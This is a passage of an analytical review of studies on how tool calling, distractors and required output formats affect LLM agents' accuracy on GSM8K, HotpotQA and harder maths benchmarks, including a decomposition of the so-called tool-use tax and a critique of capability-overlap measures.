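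Adding distractors changes the text of a prompt, which could make a model more or less likely to call a tool for reasons unrelated to the distractors' content. If each method is tested with only one prompt, an estimate of how much distractors widen the gap could therefore be several points too high or too low. Repeating the comparison with several wordings would show how much of the change comes from the distractors.

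### The reversal in NoisyBench

Lee and colleagues found the opposite of the GSM8K result. They used smolagents, an open-source library for building agents, to give three open reasoning models (Qwen3-4B-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking) tools such as a calculator and a retriever, which searches for relevant text. The agents beat the same models without tools on clean inputs, but did worse than them when given random documents, random chat histories or hard negatives.

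A reversal of this kind is strong evidence of amplification if it holds up. The gap was negative on clean inputs and positive on noisy ones, so it must have widened, whether the comparison uses percentage points, ratios or error rates.

The size of the reversal is unknown because Lee and colleagues present the results in a bar chart without printed values and give no numbers for the agents in their text or appendix. They also report no margins of error for the comparison, so it is hard to judge whether a small difference between two bars could be due to chance.

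They also don't state which of NoisyBench's eleven datasets the chart covers. This matters because the two TauBench datasets already require the model to call tools, so the comparison there would be between an agent and an agent with extra tools.

The averaging method could matter too. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean for their main results, and it is very sensitive to low scores such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's 0.8 on the retail tasks with hard negatives. If the chart uses the same average, a fall in that score from 0.8 to 0.4 would cut the model's overall result from 6.3 to about 3.7, even if the agent matched the model without tools on the other ten datasets. The other two models had no scores that low without the extra tools, so the averaging method could not easily explain the reversal for all three.

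### Three explanations

Lee and colleagues propose three reasons why agents suffer more from distractors:

- **Trust.** Agents treat tool results and other text in the context as reliable evidence, including the distractors.
- **Partial hypotheses.** An agent forms a tentative conclusion from a distractor, and the conclusion goes back into the context and influences its later steps.
- **Corrupted choice of tool.** Distractors lead the agent to call the retriever or another tool repeatedly, and the results add more irrelevant text.

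All three are plausible, but Lee and colleagues did not test any of them separately. Researchers could test the first by correcting the tool results while leaving the distractors in the prompt. They could test the second by removing a mistaken conclusion from the context partway through and seeing whether the agent recovers. Testing the third would require recording which tools the agent called, and why, on clean and noisy versions of the same question.

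Wang and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They found that agents across model families lost much more accuracy to noise in tool results than to noise in the user's messages. They suggest that an agent can often work out what a rambling user means, but a corrupted tool result leaves it without the evidence it needs. This fits the first explanation, but missing evidence may simply be harder to overcome than bad phrasing, whether or not the agent trusts its tools too much. Controlled tests with misleading tool results are a better way to study both trust and how errors spread.

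Zhang and colleagues' counts of tool calls bear on the third explanation. On HotpotQA, distractors raised GPT-4.1-mini's average from 1.17 tool calls per question to 1.60, but its accuracy fell by less than a point and the gap did not widen. Extra calls need not do much harm, at least when the agent is searching a small amount of text.

### Why the two studies might disagree

The two studies differ in so many ways that no single difference can be identified as the cause.

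| | Zhang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Calculator for maths; sentence search and reading for HotpotQA | Retriever, calculator and similar tools |
| Distractors | Short added sentences | Mostly over 12,000 tokens, placed before the question |
| Agent on clean inputs | 16 to 40 points behind on GSM8K, about level on HotpotQA | Ahead |
| Warning about noise | Yes, more detailed for the agent | None reported |
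| Models | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1-mini | Three open models trained to reason at length |

Whether distractors widen the gap probably depends in large part on the tools. A retriever can bring distractors into the context, but a calculator can't, because it returns only the result of the expression it receives. Lee and colleagues don't describe what their retriever searched, but if that text included the distractors, their agents may have seen the same misleading passage twice, once in the prompt and once as a tool result. The HotpotQA results slightly support this idea, since the agents there could search and the gap widened a little for two of the three models.

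The length of the distractors may also matter. An agent's context grows with every call, and an agent that starts with 12,000 tokens of irrelevant text has to find its own earlier results among them. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' test had much less to read and made only about 1 to 1.5 calls per GSM8K problem. A mistaken conclusion had few later steps to influence, so these tests could hardly have supported Lee and colleagues' second explanation, even if it is correct.

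Finally, the software that runs the agent could account for some of the disagreement. *DuMateBench* (2026) tested Opus 4.8 in five agent systems on folders that contained old versions, duplicates and files with conflicting values. Between the normal and highest levels of noise, Hermes lost 20.1 points, Claude Code 18.5, OpenCode 10.5, OpenClaw 9.5 and DuMate 1.7. DuMate shares its name with the benchmark, so its developers may have designed it with these tasks in mind. Even without DuMate, the largest loss is about twice the smallest. Lee and colleagues used only smolagents, and another system might have given a smaller reversal or none.

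An experiment that varied the distractors and the tools separately could settle much of this. It could start with Zhang and colleagues' clips problem and add a sentence in which Marcus sells clips to 30 friends in April. One agent would have only a calculator, and another would also have a search tool that could return the sentence about Marcus. If the gap widened for both agents, usable numbers in the prompt would be enough to widen it. If it widened only for the agent with the search tool, the more likely cause would be the tool returning the distractor.

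## The accuracy cost of the tool-calling procedure

On GSM8K, the agents scored 16 to 40 points lower than reasoning alone, even on clean problems. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a "tool-use tax", the accuracy a model loses by adopting the format and procedure of tool calling, before counting any benefit from the tool. If the tax exceeds that benefit, an agent with a perfect calculator can still do worse than the same model without one.

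Zhang and colleagues ran each model under seven conditions to measure the accuracy loss from the tool-calling procedure. Four conditions form a sequence from reasoning alone to using a working tool, and the other three test possible causes of the loss.

### From reasoning alone to a working tool

Each condition in the chain adds one thing to the condition before it:

1. **Reasoning alone.** The model writes out its steps and then answers.
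2. **Tool-style prompt.** The prompt adopts the format used for function calling, but the model has no tool to call.
3. **No-op tool.** The model can call a tool and goes through the whole procedure, but a stand-in program returns nothing useful. On the clips problem, the model could send 48/2 and would not get 24 back.
4. **Working tool.** The calculator returns 24.

If *A*₁ to *A*₄ are the accuracies under these four conditions, the difference between the agent and reasoning alone splits into three parts:

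*A*₄ − *A*₁ = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) + (*A*₃ − *A*₂) + (*A*₄ − *A*₃)

The first bracket is the format cost, the second is the procedure cost and the third is the tool gain. A negative number means the model lost accuracy at that step.

On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 85.44% with reasoning alone, 84.84% with the tool-style prompt, 30.64% with the no-op tool and 52.08% with the working calculator. The format cost is 84.84 − 85.44 = −0.60 points, the procedure cost is 30.64 − 84.84 = −54.20, and the tool gain is 52.08 − 30.64 = +21.44, for a net change of −33.36. The calculator recovered only about two-fifths of the accuracy lost to the format and the procedure.

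| Task and model | Format cost | Procedure cost | Tool gain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | −33.36 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | −15.64 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | −14.12 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | −3.87 | −14.23 | +15.63 | −2.47 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | −0.17 | −1.91 | +0.96 | −1.12 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | −1.40 | −0.78 | +1.57 | −0.62 |

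On HotpotQA, the net loss is only 0.6 to 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a single bad step can ruin a calculation, whereas a model can often answer a factual question from partial evidence or from memory. The results for the two larger models fit this. They lost less than two points with a search tool that returned nothing and gained less than two with a working one. They could evidently answer most of the questions without searching, so their small losses don't show that the tool-calling procedure lowers accuracy only slightly when a model needs to search.

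Qwen3-4B's larger accuracy losses on HotpotQA may be partly due to stricter scoring. Its answers had to match the reference answer exactly, while the other two models got credit for any answer that contained it.

### The tax on clean problems

The figures above are averages over the clean problems and the four noisy versions. Separating the two shows how much of the accuracy lost to the tool-calling procedure on GSM8K depends on distractors. Each pair below gives the clean figure first, then the average for the noisy versions.

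| Model, on GSM8K | Format cost | Procedure cost | Tool gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −5.20 / +0.55 | −51.40 / −54.90 | +16.80 / +22.60 |
| Qwen3-32B | −14.00 / −12.55 | −26.60 / −27.90 | +24.20 / +25.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −5.00 / −3.70 | −40.00 / −37.40 | +27.20 / +27.90 |

Almost all of the accuracy loss from the tool-calling procedure already occurs on problems without distractors. Distractors increased the loss by 3.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.3 points for Qwen3-32B, and reduced it by 2.6 points for GPT-4.1-mini.

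The split also helps explain why distractors narrowed Qwen3-4B's reasoning-tool gap by 8 points. Its format cost of −0.60 averages a 5-point loss on clean problems and a slight gain on noisy ones. The difference between those two results accounts for 5.75 of the 8 points, and it appeared before the model had any tool to call. The agent's more detailed warning about noise might explain this, but Zhang and colleagues don't print the tool-style prompt, so it's unclear whether that prompt included the warning.

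### What the no-op tool measures

The large accuracy loss attributed to the tool-calling procedure comes from a condition in which the agent could hardly succeed. The agent's prompt for maths problems tells it to use the calculator for all arithmetic and adds "do NOT compute in your head". This rule is reasonable when the calculator works, but the no-op agent's calculator did not. If that agent had the same prompt, as the design implies, it had no permitted way to work out that half of 48 is 24, so it usually had to break the rule to get a problem right.

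The result also depends on what the stand-in returns, which Zhang and colleagues don't specify in their text. An error message might lead the model to do the sum itself, while a zero or a blank might end up in the answer. The accuracy loss attributed to the procedure could therefore be very different, even though the model would follow the same procedure in both cases.

The ban on mental arithmetic probably exaggerates both the procedure cost and the tool gain. It stops the no-op agent from doing sums that the model can do unaided, and those sums then count towards the tool gain when the calculator works. This doesn't change the net loss of 33.36 points, because the no-op score cancels out of the formula.

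Comparing the tool-style prompt directly with the working calculator, without the no-op condition, is more reliable. On GSM8K, adding the working calculator lowered accuracy by 32.8 points for Qwen3-4B, 10.2 for GPT-4.1-mini and 2.8 for Qwen3-32B. Most of Qwen3-32B's loss had already occurred when the prompt changed, before it had a tool. On HotpotQA, the same step changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.4 points. The tool, including the procedure for calling it, therefore clearly lowered accuracy for two of the three models on GSM8K and made little difference elsewhere.

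The formula can't be used to test whether this account is right, because it is an identity and its three parts would add up to the net loss whatever the two middle scores were. The size of each part also depends on the order of the steps. If Zhang and colleagues had started by giving the calculator to the model that reasoned alone, with a program inserting the results automatically, as the original GSM8K calculator did, the tool gain would have been smaller. Qwen3-4B solved 85.44% of the problems by reasoning alone, so the calculator could have added at most 14.56 points. A tool gain of 21.44 points is possible only because the earlier steps had lowered the score. The same applies to the other two models, which had tool gains of 25 and 28 points but could have improved by at most 9 points over reasoning alone.

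### Reasoning before or after the answer

The two printed prompts also place the model's reasoning at different points in the final response. Both require that response in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. The prompt for reasoning alone puts the reasoning in the first field, with an instruction to write it before anything else. The agent's response starts with fields for the evidence and the final answer, followed by a "reasoning" field that briefly explains the passages it used.

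The order of the steps and the answer matters because Wei and colleagues found that writing the steps after the answer gave about the same accuracy as writing no steps. Zhang and colleagues' agent could write some reasoning before its first tool call, but its prompt doesn't ask for any. If it writes none, it has to go from the problem to an expression such as 48+48/2 in one step.

The comparison may therefore be between a model that reasons at length and one that reasons less but has a calculator. The agent is less accurate with this prompt, but that result can't separate the effect of calling a tool from the effect of skipping intermediate steps. A fairer test would ask both methods to write out those steps first and let the agent do easy sums itself. If the agent were still less accurate, the calling procedure would be a much more likely cause.

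### Which answers the agent lost

Zhang and colleagues also classified each of the agent's wrong answers by the first condition in the chain that got the question wrong. If reasoning alone had already failed, they called the failure genuine. They attributed all other failures to the tool-use protocol, their term for the format and procedure together.

| Task and model | Agent's wrong answers | Share that reasoning alone got right | Accuracy of reasoning alone on all questions |
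|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 1,198 | 79.4% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 606 | 75.8% | 91.4% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 585 | 69.7% | 90.7% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 494 | 22.7% | 74.8% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 303 | 26.7% | 84.2% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 242 | 37.2% | 87.1% |

The last two columns would be equal if the agent's mistakes were unrelated to how hard the model finds each question. They are fairly close on GSM8K, especially for Qwen3-4B, so the agent often failed problems well within the model's ability. But they are far apart on HotpotQA, because the two methods mostly failed on the same questions.

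This supports the idea that something about the tool condition, rather than the difficulty of the problems, caused most of the GSM8K losses. It doesn't show that the calling procedure was responsible, because a prompt that discouraged the model from reasoning before it answered would produce the same pattern.

The finer breakdown is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues count errors that first appear with the no-op tool as procedure errors, and these made up between 45% and 59% of the GSM8K errors. But the no-op agent failed about half of all problems for the two larger models and 69% for Qwen3-4B. Suppose the agent misreads "half as many" and sends 48+48×2 to the tool. It would fail even with a working calculator because the expression is wrong, but with the no-op tool it fails because it gets no result. The error is therefore counted as a procedure error, although the agent misread the problem.

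A small net loss can also result from larger gains and losses that partly cancel out. On 1,785 HotpotQA questions, the Qwen3-4B agent failed about 112 that the model had answered correctly by reasoning alone and correctly answered about 68 that it had failed that way, for a net loss of 44.

### Clean evidence and supplied answers

The other three conditions each change one part of the working agent. The first replaces the noisy text with clean evidence. It changed GSM8K accuracy by no more than 4 points and raised HotpotQA accuracy by 0.2 to 2.1 points. On GSM8K problems that were already clean, its scores still differed from the ordinary agent's by 1.2 to 1.4 points, so some of these changes may just be variation between runs.

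Other evidence suggests that agents often go wrong after reading their input correctly. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models to choose an agent's next action and, separately, to answer factual questions about the same situation. In the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the model answered every factual question correctly. Most of these systems choose from a list of actions without writing out reasoning, so the result applies only loosely to Zhang and colleagues' agents.

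The second condition, called an oracle calculator, returns the correct final answer to the problem whatever expression the agent sends, so it does more than calculate correctly. It raised accuracy on GSM8K from 52.08% to 89.20% for Qwen3-4B, from 75.76% to 93.40% for Qwen3-32B and from 76.60% to 82.24% for GPT-4.1-mini. Zhang and colleagues conclude that computation is the main bottleneck.

However, the ordinary calculator already calculates correctly, so the oracle must have helped mainly by compensating for wrong or incomplete expressions, whether the model had misread the problem, used a distractor or planned the calculation badly. Zhang and colleagues found that the most common failure among the Qwen agents was too few successful tool steps to complete the calculation, which accounted for 58% of Qwen3-4B's errors and 70% of Qwen3-32B's. On the clips problem, for example, an agent might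 send 48/2 to the calculator and give the result, 24, as its final answer. A better calculator would not fix these failures of planning or of knowing when to stop.

Oddly, GPT-4.1-mini scored 8 points lower with the correct answer supplied than with reasoning alone. This may be because the oracle confuses an agent that works in stages. If the agent calls the tool with 48/2 and receives the final answer, 72, it may treat 72 as the number of clips sold in May and add 48 to it. GPT-4.1-mini made the most calls on the paraphrased problems, averaging 2.15, and its accuracy there was 76.4%. On the other versions it made about 1.2 calls and scored 83% to 85%. Five versions are too few to confirm the explanation, but the oracle result is clearly not an upper limit on this model's accuracy with a better tool.

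The third condition limited the agent to a single turn, in which it could still make several tool calls. On GSM8K, the normal agent scored 4.4 points higher than the single-turn agent with Qwen3-4B, 3.7 points higher with GPT-4.1-mini, and about the same with Qwen3-32B. Extra turns therefore did not cause the agents' lower accuracy.

The agents averaged only 1.05 to 1.45 calls per GSM8K problem, so errors in the calling procedure had little opportunity to spread through the later steps of a calculation in the way Zhang and colleagues suggest. Their GSM8K results measure the accuracy lost by using a calculator about once, and provide little evidence about agents that work for dozens of turns.

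### The cost of a required format

Part of this cost comes from the fixed format that tool calls require. Researchers had already studied the effect of such formats, because software often needs a model's answer in a form that another program can read. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that fixed formats reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in ordinary text and 74.7% when the prompt only asked for JSON. When the prompt also specified the fields, its average score fell to 49.3%, with wide variation between different wordings of the prompt.

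Some of the losses came from formatting errors. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% with specified fields, but 60% of its JSON responses to GSM8K contained errors that made them unreadable to a program. GPT-3.5 Turbo made almost no such errors, so its loss needs another explanation. Tam and colleagues found one on a different task, where the model had to join the last letters of several words. When they switched on the setting that guarantees valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasons every time, which in effect turned off chain of thought. The agent's answer format in Zhang and colleagues' test has the same weakness.

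Critics replied that the comparison had been unfair. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, separated two things that earlier studies had often changed together: asking for a format in the prompt, and enforcing it by blocking any token that would break it. They proved that enforcement alone can't make a correct answer less likely under certain conditions. Let *P* be the probability that the model writes the correct answer, given a fixed prompt and fixed reasoning. At step *t* of that answer, let *Z*ₜ be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens. Blocking the others rescales the permitted ones by 1/*Z*ₜ, so for an answer of *T* tokens the new probability is:

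*P*′ = *P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*_T) ≥ *P*

No *Z*ₜ exceeds 1, so *P*′ is at least as large as *P*. The proof assumes that the correct answer fits the required format. It also takes the reasoning as given, so it doesn't cover a format that leads the model to reason less, which is the main concern with the agent's prompt. In tests on open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that differences in the prompts and output formats accounted for most of the apparent losses from enforcement.

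*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from a larger experiment with ten models on mathematics, science and logic. For the six open models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by only 1.6 more. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B lost 9.1 and 6.8 points on competition mathematics when the prompt asked for JSON. These losses largely disappeared when the models could reason privately before responding. Three of the four closed models lost little or nothing from the request alone, so structured output doesn't inherently reduce accuracy.

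These losses are much smaller than the procedure cost of 28 to 54 points that Zhang and colleagues found on GSM8K. They are closer to the format cost in that study, but the two aren't directly comparable because its reasoning-alone prompt already requires JSON. *The Format Tax* also warns against applying its results to function calling, where the structure can determine whether an action is correct as well as how it looks.

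### Forced and optional calls

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested function calling more directly. On GSM8K, asking for JSON changed the scores of four models by no more than 4 points. On 100 harder competition problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 60% when it reasoned freely but 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call. The function-call responses contained the inputs to the call with no reasoning before them, and were less than half as long as the free responses.

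When the call was optional, the loss almost disappeared. GPT-4o-mini scored 57%, though it used the function on only 8 of the 100 problems. GPT-4o is a better test because 70 of its 100 responses included both written reasoning and a call. It also scored 57%, compared with 56% when it reasoned freely. The function did not help solve the problems, so it could not have offset a loss caused by the calling procedure. For GPT-4o, making a call did not measurably reduce accuracy as long as the model could also write out its reasoning.

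It's unclear whether Zhang and colleagues forced their agents to call a tool in the main experiment. They describe requiring a first call in the runs used to train their gate, a small program meant to reduce the accuracy loss, but don't mention this requirement for the main runs. Their agents did average at least one call per GSM8K problem in every version. If the main runs also began with a forced call, much of the accuracy loss could come from the model having no chance to reason first.

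Other results from Fan need more caution. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% on the hard problems when it had to fill in a long JSON form, whereas *The Format Tax* found no loss for the same model with simpler forms. Fan attributes much of the drop to responses that hit the length limit before they finished. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the space, so length limits don't explain every case. Still, the accuracy loss depends on how much the form requires and how hard the problem is. Fan also cites Yuan and colleagues, whose causal analysis found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

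### Code in place of reasoning

Tools can also displace reasoning when their use is optional. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this "tool-induced myopia", meaning that the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. For example, a model asked to find a minimum may write a program that tries many values and reports the smallest, without showing that no smaller value exists, so its argument is incomplete even if its answer is correct.

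Seven models attempted 1,000 competition problems, with and without a tool that runs Python code. The problems were chosen so that code would help but would not be enough for a full solution. Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with the tool, and o4-mini gained the most, from 45.1% to 64.4%. But among correct answers, all seven models left out more steps of the reference solution when they had the tool. They made fewer arithmetic mistakes but, in nearly all cases, more logical errors and unsupported assumptions.

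The evidence about reasoning quality is weaker than the evidence about accuracy, because a model can leave out a step of the reference solution when it finds a different valid route. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare the solutions, and it preferred those written without the tool for five of the seven models. The exceptions were o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two that gained most in accuracy. Solutions with more tool calls tended to do worse in the comparison, but harder problems may cause both the extra calls and the weaker arguments.

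These results support part of Zhang and colleagues' account, since a tool can change how a model reasons even when every call works. They also show that a model can reason less thoroughly and still get more answers right if the tool does work that is difficult for the model.

GPT-4.1-mini was tested in both studies. Its accuracy fell by 14.1 points on GSM8K with a calculator, but only from 30.0% to 28.7% on competition problems with Python, which could be due to chance. The problems and tools were different, and using the tool was optional in the second study, which may have limited the loss. Having a tool available therefore doesn't always lower the model's accuracy by 14 points, and much of the loss on GSM8K may come from instructions that made it use a calculator for sums it could already do.

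## When a tool adds something the model cannot do alone

A calculator can raise accuracy only on problems that the model would otherwise get wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore took the questions that the model seemed to answer correctly because of a tool and measured what share it could already answer by reasoning alone. They call this share the capability overlap. In their view, a high overlap explains why the tools' benefit did not make up for the tool-use tax.

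### Capability overlap and its base rate

The measure starts with the "tool-benefited" questions, which the agent answered correctly with a working tool but incorrectly with the no-op tool. If *B* is the set of these questions:

overlap = (questions in *B* that reasoning alone also solves) / (all questions in *B*)

An overlap of 100% would mean that the model could also solve without the tool every problem that the tool helped it solve. On GSM8K, the overlap ranged from 89.6% to 95.4%, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the calculator's benefit was redundant.

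However, reasoning alone solves 85% to 91% of GSM8K questions, so the overlap would be about that high even if the calculator had rescued questions at random. The table compares each overlap with this base rate and, in the last column, with a stricter one.

| Task and model | Tool-benefited questions | Overlap | Accuracy of reasoning alone, all questions | Accuracy of reasoning alone, questions the agent solved |
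|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 673 | 89.6% | 85.4% | 91.0% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 669 | 94.0% | 91.4% | 96.4% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 780 | 95.4% | 90.7% | 97.1% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 332 | 88.0% | 74.8% | 94.7% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 58 | 67.2% | 84.2% | 95.9% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 57 | 56.1% | 87.1% | 94.9% |

The stricter base rate is needed because the agent solved every tool-benefited question, and the questions it solves tend to be easier than average. On GSM8K, the overlap is 3 to 5 points above the first base rate and 1 to 2 points below the stricter one. So the calculator's benefits were not particularly concentrated on problems that the models could already do. The overlap is high because these models can do nearly all the problems.

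On HotpotQA, the overlap for the two stronger models is far below both base rates. With reasoning alone, Qwen3-32B missed 19 of its 58 tool-benefited questions and GPT-4.1-mini missed 25 of its 57, which suggests that search helped the models answer some questions they could not answer by reasoning. The numbers are small, though, and each HotpotQA question appears in five versions, so the 19 could come from as few as four different questions.

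Some of these apparent rescues may also be due to chance. When the working search tool replaced the no-op tool, Qwen3-32B gained its 58 questions but lost about 41 others. GPT-4.1-mini gained 57 and lost about 29. A model may answer a borderline question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next, and it will often miss the same questions when it uses reasoning alone. That would lower the overlap even if the search had found nothing useful.

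### What each method solves that the other misses

Counting the questions that only one method solves shows more directly what a tool adds. Qwen3-4B was tested on 2,500 GSM8K items (500 problems in five versions each). Reasoning alone solved 2,136 of them, and the agent solved 1,302. Of the 1,198 items the agent failed, reasoning alone solved 79.4%, or about 951, and neither method solved the other 247. Both methods therefore solved 1,185 items (2,136 minus 951), and the agent solved 117 that reasoning alone missed.

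The same calculation for the other models gives these approximate counts:

| Task and model | Both | Reasoning only | Agent only | Neither | Reasoning alone | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 1,185 | 951 | 117 | 247 | 85.4% | 90.1% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 1,825 | 460 | 69 | 146 | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 1,860 | 408 | 55 | 177 | 90.7% | 92.9% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 1,223 | 112 | 68 | 382 | 74.8% | 78.6% |
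| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 1,421 | 81 | 61 | 222 | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 1,464 | 90 | 79 | 152 | 87.1% | 91.5% |

The perfect chooser in the last column is an imaginary system that always picks the method with the right answer if there is one. It would raise Qwen3-4B's GSM8K accuracy from 85% to 90%, so the agent solved some problems that reasoning alone did not, even though it lost 33 points overall.

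These gains are upper limits, and they probably overstate what the tools contributed. Two runs of reasoning alone would also differ on some questions, so a perfect chooser between them would beat either one. Of the 117 problems that only Qwen3-4B's agent solved, 70 were tool-benefited. The agent also solved the other 47 with a no-op calculator, which returned nothing useful, so it can't have needed the calculator for those. On HotpotQA, the same was true of 42 of Qwen3-32B's 61 questions and 54 of GPT-4.1-mini's 79.

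*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026), a separate study of agents that work with images, used a stricter version of the overlap test. It counted a success as tool-only if the model failed the question in two different settings without tools, which reduces the number of questions that end up in this group by luck. For most types of task, tool-only successes made up a single-digit or low double-digit percentage.

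One reason for high overlap is that models often call a tool to check an answer they already have. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) calls this "confirmatory" tool use and gives the example of Qwen3-235B-Thinking running Python to verify its own reasoning. Such a call can catch a mistake, but it doesn't improve accuracy when the reasoning was already right.

### Calculations that are too hard to write out

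Tools help much more when the model can't reliably do the work itself. *PAL*, short for program-aided language models (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), was an early demonstration. The model writes a Python program for an interpreter to run, the same basic method that Shi and colleagues later tested with distractors. On GSM8K, this raised Codex's accuracy from 65.6% with chain of thought to 72.0%. Even that modest gain may depend on the prompts, since Shi and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods on that benchmark.

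Gao and colleagues pointed out that about half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8. They made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. Chain of thought fell to 23.1% accuracy on it, while programs still solved 61.2% of the problems. The researchers also compared 25 pairs of chain-of-thought answers to the original and harder problems. The steps were nearly identical in 16 pairs, so the model usually set up the right calculation but got the arithmetic wrong.

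Programs also helped on a counting task whose questions include irrelevant items. A typical question lists a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, two tables and several other things, and asks how many vegetables there are. Codex scored 73.0% with chain of thought and 96.7% with programs. When it used programs, the model still had to leave out the furniture, and the interpreter only added up the numbers.

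Models newer than Codex can also gain a lot from tools when the calculation is hard enough. *MathConstraint* (2026) generated 329 combinatorial problems with answers that a program can check. Claude 4.6 Sonnet solved 18.5% of them without tools and 70.5% when it could run Python. It mostly wrote simple loops that tried one possibility after another, which a computer can do quickly but a model would have to write out at length. Other models gained much less, and the models ranked differently with tools than without.

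In an extreme case, the model can do almost nothing without the tool. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two Qwen3 thinking models on long symbolic problems. The models took one step with code execution, then had to take the next with it switched off. They got that next step right in at most 0.4% of 500 trials, no better than guessing among 220 options, and further attempts did not help.

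### The theory of tool-integrated reasoning

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, set out to prove that tools extend what a model can solve. They work with the set of responses that a model has a reasonable chance of producing. For a question *x*, a model that produces response *y* with probability *p*(*y* | *x*), and a small threshold ε, this set is the model's empirical support:

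supp_ε(*p*) = { *y* : *p*(*y* | *x*) ≥ ε }

Their theorem holds that for some problems, the support of a model with tools contains everything in the support of the same model without them, and more besides. To show the "more", they use a problem whose solution includes the output of a random function. The output is a string of *m* bits that nobody can predict without running the function. A model with the tool runs it and copies the result, while a model without the tool has to guess. If *y*\* is a correct response, then:

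*q*(*y*\* | *x*) = *p*(*y*\* | *x*) × 2^(−*m*)

where *q* is the probability without the tool and *p* the probability with it. For a long enough string, *q* falls below any useful threshold.

This half of the proof is sound. The other half, that the model loses nothing by having the tool, relies on the model always being able to choose not to call it. That shows only that the probability of each tool-free response stays above zero, but the theorem requires it to stay above ε. Suppose a model reasoning alone writes a certain correct solution 60% of the time. If it calls the tool in 90% of runs once it has one, and otherwise behaves as before, it will write that solution only 6% of the time. If ε is 10%, the solution is no longer in the support. The runs that use the tool may reach the right answer in another way, but the proof doesn't guarantee that. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict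 with the agents' losses on GSM8K.

Lin and Xu also make a more practical argument about length. A program that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens to write, however long it runs. A model that checked the numbers in its written reasoning would need millions of steps. Every model can process only a limited amount of text, and whatever the limit, there are problems the model can solve by writing a program but has no room to solve in words.

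This argument is more relevant to real models than the random function, but it applies only when the input is short. One of their examples is a system of 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, which a single line of code can solve. But writing out its million coefficients in the prompt could use up the budget before the model began. The tool saves space here only if the data is stored where the program can read it directly.

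To test their account, they trained Qwen3-8B to use Python and compared it with the ordinary Qwen3-8B on 512 very hard competition problems. Each model had 256 attempts at each problem, and one right answer counted as solving it. About 79 problems (15.4%) were solved only by the model with Python, and about 9 (1.8%) only by the ordinary model.

Only the model with Python had the extra training, so the training may explain part of its advantage. Lin and Xu cite earlier work in which similar training without tools did not increase the number of problems a model could solve given many attempts. That makes training a less likely explanation, though a text-only model with the same training would have been a better comparison. Responses were also limited to 16,384 tokens, and a higher limit might have helped the model without Python more than the model with it.

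Even on the problems that depended most on mathematical insight rather than heavy computation, the model with Python was about 9% ahead after 256 attempts. It used short programs to test guesses and look for patterns, as well as to calculate. When Lin and Xu changed the training to encourage earlier calls to Python, the average rose from 1.3 to 3.3 rounds of code per problem, but accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition stayed about the same.

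A tool might also help a model during training and then become unnecessary. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained an image model with a zoom tool to answer questions about where objects are in photographs. By the end of training, the model used the tool in about 2% of its attempts and scored 59.2%. A version that could not zoom during this training scored 58.1%. The difference is small and might not appear in another training run. Both versions also started from a model that had already learned to use the tool.

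### Gains by task

Whether a tool supplies what the model lacks depends heavily on the task. In *TIDE-Bench*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on the same questions with and without tools. The tools were search for factual questions and code execution for mathematics.

| Task | What it tests | Average change with tools, in points | Systems that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | +25.9 | 7 of 8 |
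| HotpotQA | Questions that need several facts | +4.1 | 6 of 8 |
| SQuAD v2 | Questions that may have no answer | −7.4 | 2 of 8 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | −3.3 | 1 of 8 |
| MATH | Competition maths | −2.4 | 1 of 8 |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad maths | −0.6 | 4 of 8 |

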